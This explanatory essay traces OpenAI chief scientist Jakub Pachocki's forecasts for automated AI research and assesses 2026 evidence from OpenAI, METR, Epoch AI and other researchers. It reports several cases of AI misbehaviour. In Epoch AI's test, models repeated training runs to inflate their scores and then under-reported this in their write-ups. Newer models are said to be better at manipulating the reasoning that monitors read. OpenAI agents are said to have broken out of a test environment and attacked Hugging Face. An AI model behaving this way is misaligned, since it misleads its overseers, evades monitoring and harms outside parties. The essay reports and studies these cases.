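Pachocki said on OpenAI's podcast in August 2025 that he had high hopes for AI in medicine. He thought models were well suited to fields that combine a lot of reasoning with domain knowledge and intuition, and he mentioned "pretty incredible results on medicine" without saying what they were. Good results on medical questions could mean that a model diagnoses known diseases well, which is valuable but different from discovering how a disease works or how to treat it.

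Pachocki did not want OpenAI to build a separate system for each science. He said that concentrating on particular fields would bring faster progress in those fields, but that the biggest discoveries would come from general intelligence. In March 2026 he partly accepted that specialised systems can be better at the tasks they are made for. He said that a language model might not be the most efficient way to forecast the weather, and he expected something similar for protein folding, how a protein takes its three-dimensional shape. He still expected language models to drive much of the research, because reasoning in ordinary language applies to almost any subject. They could propose ideas and design experiments, and laboratories could be built around that ability.

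Experiments are the main reason that success in mathematics may not carry over. Pachocki said that a model meant to cure cancer would have to learn about the real world, perhaps by running experiments and learning from the results. The Michigan Institute for Computational Discovery and Engineering's *The Scientific Challenge Atlas* offers a useful way to sort scientific problems by what holds them back:

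- **Reasoning.** The answer is implicit in existing data and theory, but nobody has put the pieces together.
- **Computing power.** Scientists have a model of the system that they trust, but there are too many possibilities to search.
- **Measurement.** Existing data cannot settle the question, so somebody has to run new experiments or make new observations.

The institute expects most near-term progress on problems that can be solved with reasoning and computing power, such as proofs in pure mathematics. Many questions in medicine, by contrast, depend on new measurements.

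OpenAI's November 2026 announcements in physics and biology illustrate the difference. The physics result concerns the Standard Model, the theory of the known elementary particles and all the known forces except gravity. Physicists often study such theories on a lattice, a grid of points that replaces continuous space and time. OpenAI's *Science* page presents a "candidate" lattice definition of the Standard Model that does not depend on the usual approximation by a series of small corrections. The model GPT-6 Astra helped turn the idea into a detailed proof. Readers can check such a proof without an experiment, but OpenAI calls the work only a step towards defining the Standard Model in this way.

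In biology, researchers working with the company PerturbAI and the institute Scripps Research used thousands of AI agents to analyse existing data from millions of mouse brain cells. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Science Blog to Showcase AI-Driven Discoveries* (2026), the analysis took 32 minutes. The agents compared the effects of disrupting particular genes with the scientific literature and identified possible biological mechanisms. Scientists still have to test these hypotheses in the laboratory. Faster analysis does not speed up those experiments, but choosing hypotheses well could reduce the number needed.

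In OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier*, a study of how more than 1,800 scientists use ChatGPT, 98% of those surveyed expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. However, people who already use a product are likely to think well of it, and the figure doesn't measure whether discovery has sped up.

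## When an AI researcher was expected and what had arrived by late 2026

Besides solving hard problems, researchers choose what to work on, plan the work and decide when to abandon an approach. In 2025 Pachocki made several predictions about when AI would do all this by itself. OpenAI declared that it had met the first dated goal, which was due in September 2026.

### The forecasts of 2025

Pachocki was vaguest in May 2025, when he told *Nature* he expected "substantial progress" on autonomous research by the end of the decade. According to The Decoder, he thought AI that could write software "almost autonomously" might arrive in 2025. He said AI able to produce commercial results and do its own research was closest to what he had once "emotionally thought of as AGI".

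He was bolder in the Polish interview. He told This is IT that after olympiad gold, the next step was AI that could build useful programs, write books, or do research and discover new things. He expected this "before the end of next year". The interview was probably recorded in early 2025, which would mean the end of 2026. If it was recorded in late 2024, he meant the end of 2025. He listed the three abilities as alternatives, so building useful programs might be enough to fulfil the prediction.

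In the October livestream, Pachocki said OpenAI was planning for AI research interns by September 2026 and a "fully automated AI researcher" by March 2028. He presented these as internal goals and said of the dates that "we absolutely may be quite wrong about them". He also believed superintelligence, meaning systems smarter than people in many important ways, could be less than a decade away.

Altman was equally careful about the dates, saying that OpenAI had "set goals and missed them miserably before". He thought it plausible that models would begin to make small discoveries in 2026, and medium or perhaps larger ones by 2028, a forecast that people sometimes merge with Pachocki's.

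The day after the livestream, Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information wrote that Pachocki's "very specific prediction" had stood out to her, and her headline asked how realistic the 2028 date was. She called an automated AI researcher a long-standing "holy grail" for companies like OpenAI and one reason OpenAI had focused so heavily on coding. The Decoder called the roadmap "ambitious". The dates made the forecast easier to check than a forecast of "substantial progress", but OpenAI would still decide what counted as an intern.

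### Interns and researchers

At the livestream, Pachocki described the intern as a system that could "meaningfully accelerate our researchers" by using a lot of computing power. The automated researcher would complete larger projects on its own.

In spring 2026 the host of Unsupervised Learning asked Pachocki how he would recognise an AI intern. Pachocki named two differences between an intern and a researcher, as The Transcript Desk records: how long the system can work mostly alone, and how specific its instructions must be. An intern could carry out a particular idea for improving a model or running an evaluation differently. A researcher could act on an instruction as broad as "go solve alignment", meaning getting AI to do the right thing by human standards. He did not expect such a system in 2026. He also told *MIT Technology Review* that an intern should handle tasks that would take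 a person a few days, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*.

These descriptions do not quite match. A system could finish tasks lasting several days but barely speed up its users if checking its work took them almost as long as doing the work themselves. Another could speed up its users a great deal by doing thousands of short tasks, without working alone for a whole day.

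### The five-hour time horizon

Pachocki tracked progress by time horizon, the time a skilled person would need for the tasks a model can complete. He estimated a horizon of about five hours for the models of October 2025, based on the International Olympiad in Informatics, where they matched the best contestants. He did not explain the calculation, but contestants have five hours on each of two days, usually for three problems a day.

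METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI models, measures time horizons more formally. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it pays professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times those who succeed. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. The curve can be written as

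P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where P(t) is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, and β describes how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is exactly one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

For GPT-5, h was about 2 hours 17 minutes, less than half of Pachocki's figure. GPT-5 could still succeed at some longer tasks. If β were 1, for example, it would have about a 31% chance on a five-hour task. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

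Most of the gap probably comes from what each figure measures. METR does not add up the lengths of separate problems, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks. By the same rule, three olympiad problems in a five-hour session are tasks of about 1 hour 40 minutes each. However, Pachocki was comparing models with the best contestants in the world, and most programmers would need much longer for the same problems. The work also differs, since METR's longer tasks can involve repeated debugging, where each fix reveals another fault. Pachocki also gave no success rate to compare with METR's 50%.

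Neither number measures how long a model can work alone or whether it can do research. METR's tasks have clear instructions and are scored automatically, and its researchers found that models perform substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on METR's scoring choices.

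### Why he thinks automated research matters

Pachocki told This is IT that he kept coming back to research because he considered it, in a sense, the most drastic consequence of AI. A company with a capable enough model could run many copies of it on a cluster of GPUs, the chips that AI models run on, and then, he said, "we'll basically have a research laboratory". The results could change medicine and lead to new technology. They could also improve AI, which could then do more research. People in the field call this loop recursive self-improvement, or RSI.

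Unlike the scientists in a laboratory, copies of a single model share the same knowledge and blind spots. They would also compete for computing power to run their experiments. But copying a model is far quicker than training a scientist, so even a mediocre AI researcher could add a lot of labour.

Pachocki hopes to direct much of this labour at alignment. He writes in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematical research by focusing on it, but is not prioritising this because automated alignment research and RSI are more urgent. *An Alien Mind* appeared two days before OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes result.

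He also worries about who would control such a laboratory. According to The Decoder, he told *MIT Technology Review* that data centres might eventually do the work of whole corporations, leaving a handful of people with "extremely concentrated power that's in some ways unprecedented". In a company that needs thousands of employees, some may refuse to do harmful things. A few people running a data centre would not face that obstacle unless the AI itself refused.

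### What OpenAI reported in 2026

By March 2026, AI could finish experiments over a weekend that would once have taken Pachocki a week to code. A year earlier he had typed all his code by hand, without even autocomplete. He still would not let AI "take the reins and design the whole thing". According to The Transcript Desk, he told Unsupervised Learning that OpenAI was on track for the intern and that its models had contributed "minor but impactful ideas" to its research, though these were still very small compared with what he expected.

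In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) still placed all three GPT-5.6 models below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

On 6 September OpenAI announced that it had reached the intern goal "according to our measurements". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

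By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of coding agent time for every day of human work. Coding agents are AI systems that write and run code to complete a task. Assuming an eight-hour workday, agents ran for a total of about 25 hours for every eight hours that a person worked, which is possible because one person can run several at once. Before June, the agents' total had been below that of the staff.

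Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* for *Fortune*, described this as more than three days of "research output" for each human day. But OpenAI was counting the time its agents ran, so a failed eight-hour attempt adds as much to the total as a successful one.

Use was also uneven. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Experiments per person reached their highest level since tracking began in January 2025, although available computing power had also grown a lot. OpenAI warned that research as a whole would probably speed up less than these figures had risen.

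The evidence on how independently the agents worked is more useful. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, excluding unclear outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still set priorities and chose which results to pursue.

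Gear Live (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, defined it, taken the measurements and graded itself. The complaint is fair, but OpenAI did not invent the whole definition in September, since Pachocki had already spoken in March of tasks lasting a few days. The bigger change is that the definition no longer requires the system to speed up researchers meaningfully. As evidence of a speedup, OpenAI relied on indirect measures and the impression of many of its staff.

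The intern goal therefore seems to have been met if "intern" means an assistant that does specified work under supervision. The evidence is weaker if it means a system that works mostly alone for days, because people often had to intervene even on tasks of less than a day.

### Two tests of open-ended research

Researchers outside OpenAI tested abilities closer to those of the automated researcher. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent the central question from each of two unpublished papers. The agents could not look up the findings because they were not yet public. The human authors had submitted both papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and they reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

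The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 for model usage, further credit for experiments, and web access. They did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents began well, with ideas close to those of the human authors. They tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and treated weak negative results as real findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. AI reviewers pointed out many of the problems over dozens of rounds of revision, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They finished with more than half of the model budget unspent.

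Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software, Codex, and saw nearly all the same failures, so a weakness in a single model or tool is unlikely to explain them.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, used a score instead of the reviewers' judgement. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether a model could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), trains a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had never seen it. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time, no internet access, and a strong existing method to beat.

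On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. But its method made training slower, and some of the gain came from repeating almost identical training runs. Scores vary by chance from run to run, so the best of many will look good even if the method does nothing. After correcting for both problems, Owen and Bye put the figure at 15%, and Sol seemed to have achieved that by copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

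Both models' notes show that they recognised the repeated runs would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its final write-up mentioned the runs only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Such incomplete reporting matters even for an intern, because a supervisor who has to check every result saves less time.

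The training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, probably included SDPO. Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding it, but neither model matched the original result. So the models also struggled to carry out a known idea, which is more surprising than failing to invent one. The test covers only one method, and Owen and Bye say recent models do far better than those of a year earlier would have.

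AI agents can fail in these ways and still greatly speed up research, because people can choose the questions and discard the bad results while agents do much of the work in between. In November METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

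The estimate led some forecasters to expect an AI researcher sooner than Pachocki had. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now think that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They mean a system that a company would rather have, with no human researchers, than the world's best human team without AI. That is a higher standard than OpenAI's goal for March 2028. Their forecast depends on the acceleration continuing, and METR's wide range includes quite a modest speed-up.

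### What Pachocki now says about the pace

Pachocki published *An Alien Mind* on the same day that OpenAI published its figures. He writes that internal results give him a "strong expectation" that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. He expects advances in the next few years to be at least as large as those since 2023, with AI increasingly driving its own development.

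He does not want this to happen as fast as possible. He says OpenAI directs its research towards RSI because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier, but that greatly accelerating the field, especially in the short term, may not be the right choice for researchers collectively. OpenAI monitors its models by reading their chains of thought. His main concern is that this method, one of the best for checking what a model is doing, is becoming less reliable, partly because newer models are better at manipulating their own reasoning. He thinks no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer". He hopes companies will slow down voluntarily until there are shared safety standards, which outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

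Yet Pachocki also sees a strong argument for training much smarter models quickly, because people will need them to defend against other dangerous AI. Kahn calls this circular, since it answers the dangers of powerful AI with more powerful AI. Developers can build defences and still limit how fast models improve, and Pachocki says defence must not become an excuse for recklessness. But every company can make the same argument about its rivals' models, and he does not explain how to tell when it justifies going faster.

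OpenAI's experience that summer shows how hard it is to slow down. It paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. On 7 August it restricted work on Astra because of the model's possible hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, according to OpenAI, but researchers shifted computing power to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop.
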